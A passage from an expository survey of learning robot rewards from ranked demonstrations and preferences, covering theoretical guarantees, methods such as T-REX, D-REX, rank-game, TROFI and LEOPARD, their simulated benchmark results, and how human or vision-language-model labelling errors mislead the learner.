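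Defining coverage relative to the reward class can avoid the infinity. Suppose we know that the reward for one joint is a quadratic function of its velocity, but not that it peaks at 0.5. Comparisons between evenly spread velocities determine the shape of the curve, so the demonstrations don't need to include a velocity of exactly 0.5. In this example C² is about 0.4 for one step and about 8 for twenty independent steps.

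This works only because quadratics are so restricted. A flexible neural network can also represent a narrow spike at a velocity that nobody recorded, and C grows without limit as the spike gets narrower. Making the class more flexible therefore helps with realisability but makes coverage worse. A finite guarantee for continuous control requires a true assumption about how smoothly or simply the reward varies.

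### What later analyses changed

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) lets the algorithm choose what people compare. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) makes pessimism practical to compute. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) weakens the coverage requirement. All three assume realisability and a Bradley-Terry-type choice model.

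| Analysis | What the recordings must cover | Comparisons needed | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Target trajectories, relative to the reward class | Proportional to 1/ε² | None |
| Pace and colleagues | States and actions of the best policy, to learn the dynamics | Proportional to 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε_T is the loss from imperfect dynamics | Five simulated tasks |
| Kang and Oh | Whole trajectories of the best policy | Proportional to 1/ε², plus unlabelled recordings proportional to 1/ε⁴ | Eight simulated arm tasks |
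| Ren and Xie | States and actions of the best policy | Proportional to H⁴/ε² | None in the main text |

#### Comparing simulated attempts

Sim-OPRL, a method by Pace and colleagues, first learns a model of the dynamics from unlabelled recordings. It then finds policies that could still be optimal given the labels so far, simulates attempts by the two whose comparison is most uncertain, and asks a person which attempt is better. The bound no longer includes the reward coverage coefficient, because people judge the kind of behaviour that the robot might adopt.

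The recordings still have to cover the best policy well enough to learn the dynamics. Adding comparisons cannot remove ε_T, the loss that would remain even if the true reward were known. If the target is ε = 20, raising ε_T from 10 to 15 quadruples the number of comparisons in the bound.

The experiments measured how many comparisons each method needed, averaged over six runs, to come within 20 points of the optimum on a scale from 0 to 100. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, Sim-OPRL needed about 50, compared with 71 for choosing the most uncertain pairs from the recordings and 108 for choosing pairs at random. On a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed 225, compared with 642 for the most uncertain recorded pairs. These results show that a small number of comparisons can be enough in practice, but they do not test the theorem directly, because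 it assumes exact sets of plausible rewards and dynamics, while the experiments used the disagreement within small groups of neural networks.

The researchers also varied the quality of the recordings in a small artificial task. Better recordings generally reduced the number of comparisons needed, but optimal recordings with no variety made the reward hard to learn. This fits the theory, since C depends on both the quality of the recordings and whether the recorded pairs differ in informative ways.

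*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses only real recordings but chooses pairs that are informative about the best policy. It trains several value functions and picks the two trajectories whose difference in value varies most across them. During training, it also discounts the future more heavily where the value estimates differ, which is another form of pessimism. Yang and colleagues report strong results on Meta-World with as few as ten comparisons. Their theory assumes a limit on the *Eluder dimension*, roughly the longest series of comparisons in which the earlier answers never determine the next one.

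Some guarantees instead apply to robots that practise after learning from demonstrations. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that expert demonstrations can make later learning from preferences more efficient. But its bound contains a term proportional to the number of states divided by the square root of the number of demonstrations, so the bound does not apply when positions and velocities are real numbers.

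#### Turning pessimism into a game

FREEHAND's third step is generally too hard to compute, because it searches over policies and, for each one, over all plausible rewards. Kang and Oh's method, APPO, replaces this search with a game between two networks that are updated in turn. One network improves the policy. The other searches for a reward under which the policy scores worse than the recorded behaviour, and is penalised for departing from the fitted reward on recorded pairs. APPO represents the reward indirectly, through a value function, so it doesn't need to run the policy during training.

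The drawback is a weaker bound. Halving ε takes four times as many comparisons and up to 16 times as many unlabelled recordings. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the trajectory coefficient, which in the 20-step example is about a trillion. Kang and Oh note that a coefficient relative to the reward class would also work. They cite the 2023 lower bound as evidence that trajectory coverage is essential, but later results for single memoryless policies show that this reading is too strong.

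The theorem assumes a finite number of actions, but the experiments used continuous ones. A program labelled pairs of 25-step segments using the true reward and recorded a tie when the returns were close, so the labels did not follow Bradley-Terry either. The table gives average success rates over eight Meta-World tasks, calculated from the published results. P-IQL uses implicit Q-learning, so the middle column is essentially P-IQL.

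| Comparisons | APPO | Reward network with implicit Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 54% | 49% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 51% | 86% |

The two methods' results differ much more on individual tasks than on average. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button behind a wall, where the reward network almost always failed, but only 27% of the time at sweeping, against 87% for the reward network. With five runs per task, the small difference in the averages is weak evidence of which method is better in general.

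Doubling the number of comparisons, N, barely helped either method. APPO's gap to the true-reward policy fell only from 32 to 30 points, whereas it would have fallen by about 29% if it came mainly from a shortage of labels and shrank in proportion to 1/√N. The rest of the gap probably comes from something more labels wouldn't fix, such as imperfect optimisation or the difficulty of assigning credit within a segment.

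#### Less coverage, but stricter assumptions

Ren and Xie prove that per-step coverage of the best policy is enough to guarantee near-optimal performance. The theorem by Jia and colleagues also required the recordings to cover whatever policy the algorithm chose. Pessimism removes that requirement, as it does in FREEHAND.

The guarantee requires that a single memoryless policy produce both trajectories in every pair and that the return be a sum of step rewards. The value network must also be able to represent the result of each training update for every candidate reward. The H⁴/ε² rate leaves out constants that depend on the choice model. If returns can grow with the length of the task and people's error rates follow a Bradley-Terry model applied to those returns, these constants presumably grow exponentially with task length, as κ does.

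The paper also shows that when each recording has only a noisy numerical score for its total return, any algorithm may need a number of recordings proportional to H⁴/ε², even with good coverage and simple dynamics. With a reward for every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε². The extra factor of H arises because H rewards are compressed into one number.

Learning can require far more recordings if an attempt counts as a success only when every stage succeeds. Ren and Xie construct tasks with H stages where it takes on the order of 2^H recordings, or about a million for 20 stages, even though the per-step coefficient is at most 2. Almost every recording is a failure, and a failure does not show which stage went wrong. Comparing these outcomes adds no information beyond the outcomes. A person adds information by ranking a near miss above an early failure, which is a good reason to ask for rankings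 of failed toast attempts instead of only recording success.

### Checking the premises on a robot arm

Suppose a real arm receives ten commands per second and takes 30 seconds to serve the toast, so H is 300. If each step earns at most 1, guaranteeing a return within 5% of the maximum of 300 means setting ε to 15. H⁴/ε² is then 36 million, before multiplying by the coverage coefficient and the constants for the choice model.

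The labels are unlikely to satisfy the first premise. The theorems are stated in terms of the number of independent pairs, and a ranking of 12 demonstrations contains at most six comparisons that share no demonstrations. Repeating some comparisons would test the error rates, but not whether people add up rewards as the model assumes.

Realisability is difficult to check without the true reward. It can fail if the gripper touches the toast where neither camera can see it, because no function of the images can then penalise the touch, however large the network.

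Measuring coverage would require knowing the best policy, which is what the robot is trying to learn. With seven joints and 300 steps, any coverage coefficient based on exact actions is useless, so the guarantee has to rely on a simple or smooth reward. The per-step results also require all the recordings to come from one memoryless policy. A person steering the arm doesn't fit this assumption, because they remember what just went wrong and adjust, and a group of people fits it even less.

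The dynamics are easiest to learn while the arm moves freely. They are harder to learn during contact, because a small change in the angle of the spatula can determine whether the toast slides on or falls off. Errors in the learned contact dynamics contribute to ε_T, which further comparisons cannot reduce. Live practice gives the robot real outcomes instead of predictions, but it takes time, and the arm will drop the toast many times.

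No current method can certify that it has solved the optimisation problem for large neural networks. FREEHAND's guarantee covers every plausible reward in the class, but a practical system might check only five networks, which can all share the same mistake.

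## What have tests on simulated robots shown?

Simulated robots trained from ranked demonstrations have usually outperformed the best demonstration and have occasionally come close to matching a robot trained on the true reward. The standard tests use simple bodies controlled by real-valued joint torques. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, Hopper has one leg, and Ant has four. The true reward in each test depends largely on forward speed, so experimenters can use it to rank demonstrations without asking people.

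### T-REX on three robots

To get demonstrations of varying quality, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward with PPO and stopped early, after 64,000 simulator steps. They saved its policy 100 times during training, recorded a 1,000-step attempt with each saved policy, and ranked the attempts by true return. T-REX received only the worst of them. Stage 1 used the worst 9 attempts for HalfCheetah and Hopper and the worst 12 for Ant. Later stages added better attempts, up to 24 for HalfCheetah, 18 for Hopper and 40 for Ant.

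The reward networks learned from the 5,000 segment pairs described earlier, and the policy maximised the learned reward minus a hand-written penalty for large joint torques. The penalty did not come from the ranking, but it cannot explain the results, because policies trained on the penalty alone did not move forward.

The table shows how many metres each robot travelled. The T-REX figures are averages over 25 attempts, five from each of five training runs. Behaviour cloning from observation (BCO) estimates the demonstrator's actions from the recorded states and copies them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. The last column compares T-REX with PPO agents trained on the true reward. Those agents travelled 199 metres as HalfCheetah, 16 as Hopper and 182 as Ant.

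| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | BCO | GAIL | T-REX | T-REX as a share of the true-reward distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 1 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 46.9 | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 45.0 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 61.6 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah, 3 | 89.9 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 143.4 | 72% |
| Hopper, 1 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.1 | 95% |
| Hopper, 2 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 63% |
| Hopper, 3 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 99% |
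| Ant, 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3% |
| Ant, 2 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 4% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight tests, but these successes varied widely. In two stages, Hopper nearly matched the agent trained on the true reward, even though its best Stage 1 demonstration covered less than 4 metres. In Stage 1, Ant travelled three times as far as its best demonstration but covered only 3% of the possible distance.

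Videos of HalfCheetah help explain the intermediate results. The Stage 1 demonstrations show the robot crawling, and T-REX learned to crawl faster. In Stage 2, it learned a steadier version of the best demonstration's gait. The learned reward apparently extrapolated speed much better than gait. Brown and colleagues call the Stage 3 gait near-optimal, although T-REX covered 28% less ground than an agent trained on the true reward.

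T-REX's clear failure was on Ant in Stage 2, where it had 40 demonstrations and travelled less than a seventh as far as the best one. Even BCO did better. The extrapolation plots showed that the learned reward was less accurate for Ant, but Brown and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that Ant's true return also includes a bonus for staying upright and penalties for effort, so a ranking of slow attempts may depend more on steadiness than on speed.

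When Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring Hopper demonstrations in the Stage 1 ranking, T-REX still performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. They also replaced the computed ranking with the order in which the demonstrator had produced the attempts, assuming that the demonstrator improved with practice. HalfCheetah then travelled 51, 55 and 155 metres in the three stages, about as far as with the computed ranking, but Ant travelled only 1.3 metres in Stage 2.

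T-REX was also tested on eight Atari games, where the player chooses from a short list of actions. It scored higher than the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that score in four. These results are from the best of three training runs, while the robot results are averages over five.

### A ranking made from noise

If the demonstrator's order of practice can replace a person's ranking, perhaps a program can produce the whole ranking from demonstrations of similar quality. D-REX does this by making a copy of the demonstrator progressively worse:

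1. Clone a policy from the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy with noise. At each step, it takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
3. Repeat this at 20 noise levels from 0 to 0.95, recording five attempts at each.
4. Label the attempt with less noise as the better one, leaving out pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3.
5. Train a reward model on these labels with T-REX, then train a policy on the reward model.

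The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that adding noise makes the cloned policy worse. Brown and colleagues support the second assumption in their D-REX paper with a simple calculation. Suppose the cloned policy picks the best action with probability β, and noise replaces its choice with a random action with probability ε. If a random action is almost never the best one, an attempt of T steps contains about T(1 − β(1 − ε)) mistakes. For 1,000 steps and β = 0.6, that is about 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. The calculation doesn't account for one mistake leading to another, but the measured returns in Hopper and HalfCheetah did fall almost steadily as noise increased.

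A reward model trained this way gives higher rewards to behaviour that becomes rarer as noise increases, and gives no extra reward to behaviour that is equally common at every noise level. It cannot distinguish the demonstrator's intentional habits from unintentional ones. For example, if the demonstrator always picks up the toast with the gripper, the learned reward will be higher for a firm grip because noise makes the arm lose its grip. A person could have ranked an attempt with the spatula higher.

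The table gives true returns for the two robots that Brown and colleagues tested. For each method, they trained three policies and reported the one with the best average over 20 attempts.

| Robot | Best demonstration | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | −115.9 | 85.2 | 972.9 |
| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 | 2,072.0 |

D-REX scored about five times as high as the best demonstration on HalfCheetah and 77% higher on Hopper. GAIL, an ordinary imitation method that doesn't use rankings, outscored D-REX on Hopper. D-REX's Hopper score had a standard deviation of 1,574 across attempts, so the same policy must have hopped well in some and fallen early in others.

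#### How far these scores are from near-optimal

Brown and colleagues do not report a score for an agent trained on the true reward in the D-REX tests, but the distances from their T-REX tests allow a rough estimate. In the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper, the reward at each step is the forward speed minus a small penalty for large joint commands. Hopper also earns 1 for every step it stays upright. A step lasts 0.05 seconds for HalfCheetah and 0.008 seconds for Hopper.

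Summing speed over all steps gives the distance travelled divided by the duration of a time step. For HalfCheetah, 199 metres corresponds to a return of at most about 4,000. For Hopper, 16 metres corresponds to about 2,000, and staying upright for all 1,000 steps adds 1,000. The D-REX policies therefore earned roughly a quarter of the true-reward agent's return on HalfCheetah and about 70% on Hopper.

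These percentages may still be too high, because the best achievable score could be higher than a PPO agent's. Hopper's bonus also inflates the scores of weak behaviour. A Hopper that stands still for the full 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, so the demonstrator whose best score was 1,168 may have done little more than balance.

### Training the reward and the policy against each other

T-REX and D-REX both freeze the reward model before training the policy, so neither can correct the model when the policy reaches unfamiliar states. The rank-game method in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) instead updates the reward model and the policy in turn. It starts with an expert demonstration and always ranks the expert above the current policy.

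The reward network learns to output a fixed number k for what the expert does and 0 for what the policy does. Where the two overlap, squared-error training produces a compromise:

R(s, a) = k × ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)),

where ρ_E and ρ_π are how often the expert and the policy visit state s and take action a. A situation that the expert visits three times as often as the policy gets a reward of 0.75k. The policy then seeks out the situations with high rewards, and the reward network is fitted again. Once the policy behaves exactly like the expert, the reward is k/2 everywhere and there is nothing more to gain.

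#### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem limits the gap between the expert's true return and the trained policy's:

|J(π_E) − J(π̂)| ≤ (4R_E / (1 − γ)) × √(((1 − γ)ε_π + 4R_max√(2ε_r)) / k).

Here R_E is the largest true reward for one step and R_max is the largest learned one. The policy's return under the learned reward is within ε_π of the best possible, and ε_r measures the error from fitting the reward to limited data. (The main text of the paper leaves out the 2 before ε_r, but the proof requires it.)

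The proof has three main steps:

1. With limited data, the fitted reward stays close on average to the formula above, both for the expert's behaviour and for the policy's.
2. The policy nearly maximises the fitted reward, so the expert cannot score much higher under it. This is possible only if the two visit nearly the same situations equally often.
3. Two policies that do so earn similar returns under any reward function with a limited range.

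The theorem's guarantee is weak. When γ is 0.99 and k and both maximum rewards are 1, no policy can earn more than 100. With these values, the theorem allows a gap of 40 if the reward is fitted perfectly and ε_π is 1. Raising ε_r from 0 to 0.0001 increases the allowed gap to 103, which is more than any policy can earn, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. Limiting the gap to 5 would require ε_r below a billionth, even with perfect reinforcement learning.

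The guarantee also concerns matching the expert, so it guarantees a near-optimal policy only if the expert is near-optimal, and it doesn't guarantee any improvement over a poor demonstrator. It doesn't depend on ranked poor attempts. Sikchi and colleagues acknowledge that adding rankings can loosen the bound by shrinking the effective k, and hypothesise that better guidance during practice makes up for this.

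#### Locomotion, a pen and a door

Sikchi and colleagues first gave rank-game one expert recording, without the actions, for each of five locomotion tasks. They tested one version that refits the reward almost completely to the current policy before each round of practice, and another that changes the reward slowly and uses the policy's whole history. After 2 million simulator steps, the two versions scored between 87% and 101% of the expert's score across the five tasks, averaged over five runs. On a humanoid with 17 controls, both exceeded 94%, compared with 78% for the best earlier method.

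The extra training data for these results came from blends of expert and policy trajectories, each with an intermediate target between 0 and k, rather than from a ranking of poor demonstrations. This smooths the reward, so it can still guide a policy towards improvement when the policy is far from the expert's behaviour.

Sikchi and colleagues tested ranked attempts on two manipulation tasks, turning a pen with a simulated hand and opening a door with a gripper. Neither rank-game with blended data nor the earlier methods could learn these tasks from expert recordings without actions. Success is rare in both tasks, so a policy that has not yet succeeded gets little guidance. The researchers then picked ten trajectories at random from another agent's practice, ranked them by true reward and added them to the training data. Rank-game then solved both tasks. T-REX, which learned from preferences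 that included the expert, did not reach near-expert performance.

Microsoft's *Unifying learning from preferences and demonstration via a ranking game* describes this as a first for imitation learning from expert observations alone. "Alone" is misleading, since the successful runs also needed the ten ranked trajectories. Ten is few enough for a person to rank, and the result suggests that ranked failures help the robot learn how to get started.

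On the door task, rank-game still worked with 60% noise in the preferences. This result is more plausible if the noise replaced 60% of the labels with random answers, which would make only about 30% of them wrong, than if it reversed them. Reversing 60% would make most labels wrong, and it is hard to see how the ranking could still help.

Which of the two versions of rank-game adapts faster depends on what changes. After 100,000 steps of training on Hopper, Sikchi and colleagues switched the expert recordings to show backward hopping. The version that uses only current behaviour adapted faster, because the other still had to unlearn its old comparisons. When they made the robot 20% heavier instead, the version that uses the full history of behaviour recovered faster.

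### Learning from fixed recordings

Rank-game needs even more practice than D-REX. *TROFI* removes practice altogether by training the policy on recordings that the learned reward has labelled. A policy trained this way may choose actions that nobody recorded, and errors in the predicted value of those actions can make them look attractive. TROFI guards against this with an algorithm called TD3+BC, which looks for a policy that maximises

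λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

Q is the predicted return after taking the policy's action, a is the recorded action, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

The main tests used 12 locomotion datasets from D4RL, the benchmark that also supplied the recordings for CPL's human-preference tests. A program ranked the trajectories by their recorded rewards. In another 12 datasets, a simulated hand turns a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. The table shows average scores over five runs, calculated from the published results. A score of 100 again means roughly expert performance.

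| Method | Locomotion | Simulated hand |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 48.6 | 58.9 |
| TD3+BC with a constant reward | 36.3 | 1.9 |
| TD3+BC with the true reward | 82.7 | 10.3 |
| TROFI | 84.8 | 10.7 |

On locomotion, the learned reward does slightly worse than the true one when the same percentage of trajectories is ranked for every dataset, with an average between 80.0 and 82.3. TROFI reports an average slightly above the true reward's, but it uses the best result for each dataset after trying 5%, 10%, 50% and 100%. The more convincing result is that the percentage matters little, since ranking 5% of the trajectories averaged 80.3, slightly more than ranking all of them.

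On some datasets, policies trained on the learned reward scored much higher than those trained on the true reward, such as 80 against 59 on data from a mediocre Hopper. The paper attributes this to the learned rewards making future returns easier to predict. In one test, the researchers rescaled the true reward for HalfCheetah to resemble the learned one, and the policy trained on it improved. At least part of TROFI's advantage on HalfCheetah therefore came from the scale of the reward, which a ranking does not determine, rather than from information about the task in the ranking.

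Some of these datasets barely test the reward. On expert Hopper recordings, TD3+BC scored 95 even with a constant reward, because staying close to an expert is enough. The mediocre recordings are a more informative test. On these, TROFI scored 80 on Hopper, 55 on HalfCheetah and 77 on a two-legged walker, compared with 30, 37 and 11 for behaviour cloning. The paper does not compare these scores with the best recorded trajectory, so they show that TROFI improved on cloning but not necessarily on the best demonstration.

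On the simulated hand, TROFI did far worse than cloning. The ranking probably wasn't the cause, because TD3+BC also failed with the true reward. Replacing TD3+BC with implicit Q-learning, while keeping TROFI's learned reward, raised the average score from 10.7 to 49.0. That is still below cloning, so for tasks like these, copying competent demonstrations would have worked better.

### Good and bad demonstrations in one ordering

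A person teaching a robot may have a few good demonstrations, some failed ones and opinions about the robot's own attempts. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that combines all of these. (The lead researcher is Jason Brown, not Daniel Brown of T-REX.) LEOPARD represents feedback as *partial orderings*, which rank some pairs of trajectories but not others.

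Good demonstrations rank above all the robot's attempts, and bad ones rank below them. If the person has ranked the demonstrations within either group, the ordering includes those ranks. Each preference between two of the robot's attempts forms a separate ordering, so the method still works when answers contradict each other.

LEOPARD scores an ordering much as the Plackett-Luce model scores a full ranking. For each trajectory, it calculates the probability of choosing that trajectory from a set containing only itself and everything ranked below it. Suppose the learned returns are 4 for a good demonstration, 2 and 1 for two robot attempts, and 0 for a bad demonstration:

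- The good demonstration wins against the other three with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.83.
- The first robot attempt wins against the bad demonstration with probability e²/(e² + e⁰), or 0.88.
- The second robot attempt wins against the bad demonstration with probability e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), or 0.73.

The probability of the whole ordering is the product, about 0.54, and the loss is about 0.63. The product has no term for the two robot attempts relative to each other because nobody has compared them. Brown, Ek and Mullins also prove that if the total loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), the learned reward agrees with every comparison in the feedback. LEOPARD adds a penalty for rewards that change abruptly along a trajectory, then alternates between refitting the reward and training the policy.

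LEOPARD ranks the good demonstrations above the robot's current and future attempts. This is a drawback when the robot is supposed to surpass its teacher, because once it does better than a demonstration, that ranking is wrong, and each refit pushes down the reward for the better attempt. The researchers encountered the reverse problem on Cliff Walking, a small grid game where early attempts can be as bad as the bad demonstrations. For that game, they stopped ranking the robot's attempts above the bad demonstrations.

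The experiments covered HalfCheetah, Ant, Cliff Walking and a lunar landing game, with 16 training runs for each condition. When trained on preferences and good demonstrations, LEOPARD outperformed two other methods on all four tasks. One learns a reward from demonstrations and then refines it with preferences, and the other combines preferences with adversarial imitation. Neither could use the ranking of the demonstrations, so LEOPARD had more information. The researchers also chose the amount of feedback based on how much LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, which may have favoured it.

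The benefit of adding bad demonstrations is less clear. Good demonstrations alone worked best on Ant and lunar landing, and good demonstrations with preferences worked best on HalfCheetah. The full mixture worked best only on Cliff Walking. Each mixture split a limited amount of feedback between its sources, so each bad demonstration replaced some other feedback. A person who already has recordings of failures would not face that trade-off.

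### Computed rankings and cheap practice

None of the tests described here used a person's ranking, and most of the methods needed a large amount of simulated practice.

| Method | Source of the ranking | Training runs | How the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX | True return | 5, averaged | Live practice with PPO |
| D-REX | Amount of added noise | 3, best one reported | 1 million simulator steps |
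| Rank-game | Expert above learner, plus true reward for the pen and door | 5, averaged | 2 million simulator steps for locomotion |
| TROFI | Recorded true rewards | 5, averaged | Fixed recordings |
| LEOPARD | True return, with random errors in the preferences | 16, averaged | Repeated rounds of live practice |

Computed rankings make the problem easier, and adding random errors does not remove this advantage. A ranking by true return always has a reward function that explains it, and the robot's state usually contains what that function needs. People, however, may care about things that no sensor records, or change their minds halfway through ranking. The Meta-World labels in the main CPL tests were also computed, though from regret rather than return.

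The demonstrations are also unusually easy to learn from. T-REX's demonstrations came from one agent at different points in its training, so better attempts were mostly more advanced versions of the same behaviour. People steering a robot arm would differ in style as well as skill, and the reward model would have to learn which differences mattered.

For D-REX, Brown and colleagues reported the best of three training runs, which shows what is possible if someone can grade all three policies on the true reward and keep the best. Without a true reward, a person would have to watch the policies and choose. An average over five runs better indicates how a single run would do, though it still has a wide margin of error when results vary as much as they do on Hopper.

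The practice would be the hardest part to reproduce on a physical robot. At ten commands per second, a million steps on the toast arm would take about 28 hours of continuous movement. That is more than 3,300 attempts of 30 seconds each, with a person replacing the toast after each attempt. Rank-game's 2 million steps would take twice as long, and five runs of that length would take about 280 hours. A simulated Hopper can fall thousands of times without damage and restart instantly. TROFI needs no new practice, but it still needs a large set of recordings, which in these tests came from simulated agents.

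## Where do human rankings mislead the learner?

Rankings can mislead the learner when people rank some demonstrations wrongly, judge them in a way the preference model doesn't describe, or want different things from one another. Even a perfect ranking can mislead the learner, because a reward model can order every demonstration correctly using features other than the ones people were judging.

### Wrong labels

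T-REX tolerated 15% wrong pairs on Hopper, but that is only about five of the 36 pairs among nine demonstrations. The errors came from swapping neighbours in the ranking, so most involved attempts of similar quality. To test the effect of real human errors, Brown and colleagues collected labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

For each of eight Atari games, the workers watched pairs of videos from 12 demonstrations and chose the better performance or answered "not sure". Six workers judged each pair, and the most common answer became the label. The researchers dropped pairs without a clear winner, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs per game. The table shows how often the labels matched the true scores, and T-REX's best result from three training runs on those labels.

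| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 59% | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 78% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 80% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 76% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 85% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

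T-REX beat the best demonstration in five games with the workers' labels and in seven with the true ranking. Brown and colleagues give the range of accuracy as 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro. T-REX failed on Hero even with the true ranking, so the workers' labels don't explain that failure.

Label accuracy alone doesn't explain the other results. Beam Rider and Enduro had similar shares of wrong labels (20 of 54 and 24 of 58), but the Beam Rider policy scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration, while the Enduro policy scored almost nothing. On Pong, 80% of the labels were correct, but the policy did worse than the best demonstration. It seems to matter which labels are wrong, as well as how many.

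#### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a person compares tidy toast attempts with messy ones and accidentally picks the messy one 20% of the time. The chance that most of the labels are wrong is 6% after five comparisons and about 0.04% after 25. With many labels, the errors shrink the learned gap between the tidy and messy returns to about 1.4 but don't reverse it.

Suppose the person never makes a careless mistake but watches through a camera that can't see behind the plate. A messy attempt looks tidy if its crumbs land there, so the person ranks it above a slightly slower attempt that really is tidy. Twenty-five such comparisons give 25 wrong labels, and a hundred more only make the model more confident in the wrong ranking. If these pairs make up 20% of the data, the labels are 80% correct overall, just as they were for the careless person. But a robot trained on them isn't penalized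 for dropping crumbs behind the plate, and it may learn to do so because it saves time.

A majority vote helps only with errors that voters make independently. If six workers were each independently wrong 20% of the time, only about 2% of the majority labels would be wrong after dropping ties. In the Atari test, between 12% and 41% were wrong. Independent errors would leave 25% of the labels wrong only if each worker were wrong about 40% of the time. Many workers probably made the same mistake about the same pair, which more votes would not correct. Some workers may also have clicked at random, as Brown and colleagues expected, and some pairs may have been too close to call.

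Even random errors can do more damage than we would expect if they simply averaged out. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) simulated several imperfect rankers, including one that gave the wrong answer at random 10% of the time and another that made errors according to the Bradley-Terry model. The reward models still predicted held-out preferences accurately, but the policies trained on them did much worse than policies trained with error-free labels. Skalse and colleagues had proved that Bradley-Terry errors make comparisons more informative, but their result assumes unlimited comparisons.

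Averaging corrects the reward for behaviour like that in the recordings, but helps less in the unfamiliar states that a policy reaches during training. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the recorded data than those learned from error-free labels, but further from it on the states that the robot visited during training.

#### Showing people attempts they can tell apart

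People make more mistakes when the attempts look alike, so one remedy is to show them attempts that look different. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, combine this with a search for better behaviour. Their method, CMA-ES-IG, describes each behaviour with a few numbers, which a neural network can extract from recordings. It then repeats four steps:

1. Sample many candidate behaviours around the current best guess.
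2. Sort them into three clusters and show the person the behaviour at the centre of each.
3. Ask the person to rank the three.
4. Move the best guess towards the behaviours that ranked higher.

Without the clustering, the method is CMA-ES, a standard search algorithm that often shows people three nearly identical behaviours. Infogain, an alternative, picks the behaviours whose ranking would be most informative. These are easy to tell apart, but they don't necessarily get better over time. Once Infogain has a good estimate of what the person wants, it learns most from behaviours that score equally under that estimate, and these are usually mediocre.

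Fourteen people used all three methods to teach a robot arm how to hand over objects and a small social robot how to gesture. They rated each method from 0 to 8, then ranked the three from 0 (worst) to 2 (best).

| Method | Ease of use | How well the robot adapted | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 |
| Infogain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 |

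People rated CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES but not significantly easier than Infogain, which suggests that distinct choices make ranking easy. These ratings don't show that people made fewer errors.

In simulation, where the researchers knew the true preference, Infogain estimated it more accurately than CMA-ES-IG when four or eight numbers described each behaviour, but less accurately with 16 or 32. With 32 numbers, the average match to the true preference was 0.52 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.37 for Infogain, where 1 is a perfect match.

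#### Using a vision-language model as the ranker

Replacing human raters with a vision-language model removes the problem of boredom, but the model also struggles with images that look alike. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on pairs of frames from the same robot demonstration. When the frames were at most five apart, the models declined to answer 76% of the time, and only 62% of their answers were correct. When the frames were 11 to 20 apart, 97% of their answers were correct, though the models still declined two-thirds of the time.

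Vision-language models make systematic errors too. With the prompt from an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, the model's answer depended on the order of the images, and it sometimes attributed details of one image to the other. Showing each pair in random order would turn the order effect into noise but wouldn't stop the model from mixing up details. Wu and colleagues instead prompt the model to analyse each attempt separately before comparing them, and to decline if it is unsure. They report that this largely removed both problems.

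SPEAR also trains a small network to predict whether the vision-language model will answer. It multiplies that probability by how informative the answer would be, then asks about the pairs with the highest scores. On a simulated drawer-opening task, the model declined 30% of the questions chosen this way, compared with 56% under RL-VLM-F, which picks pairs at random. The time needed to reach a 30% success rate fell from 13.6 hours to 9.1.

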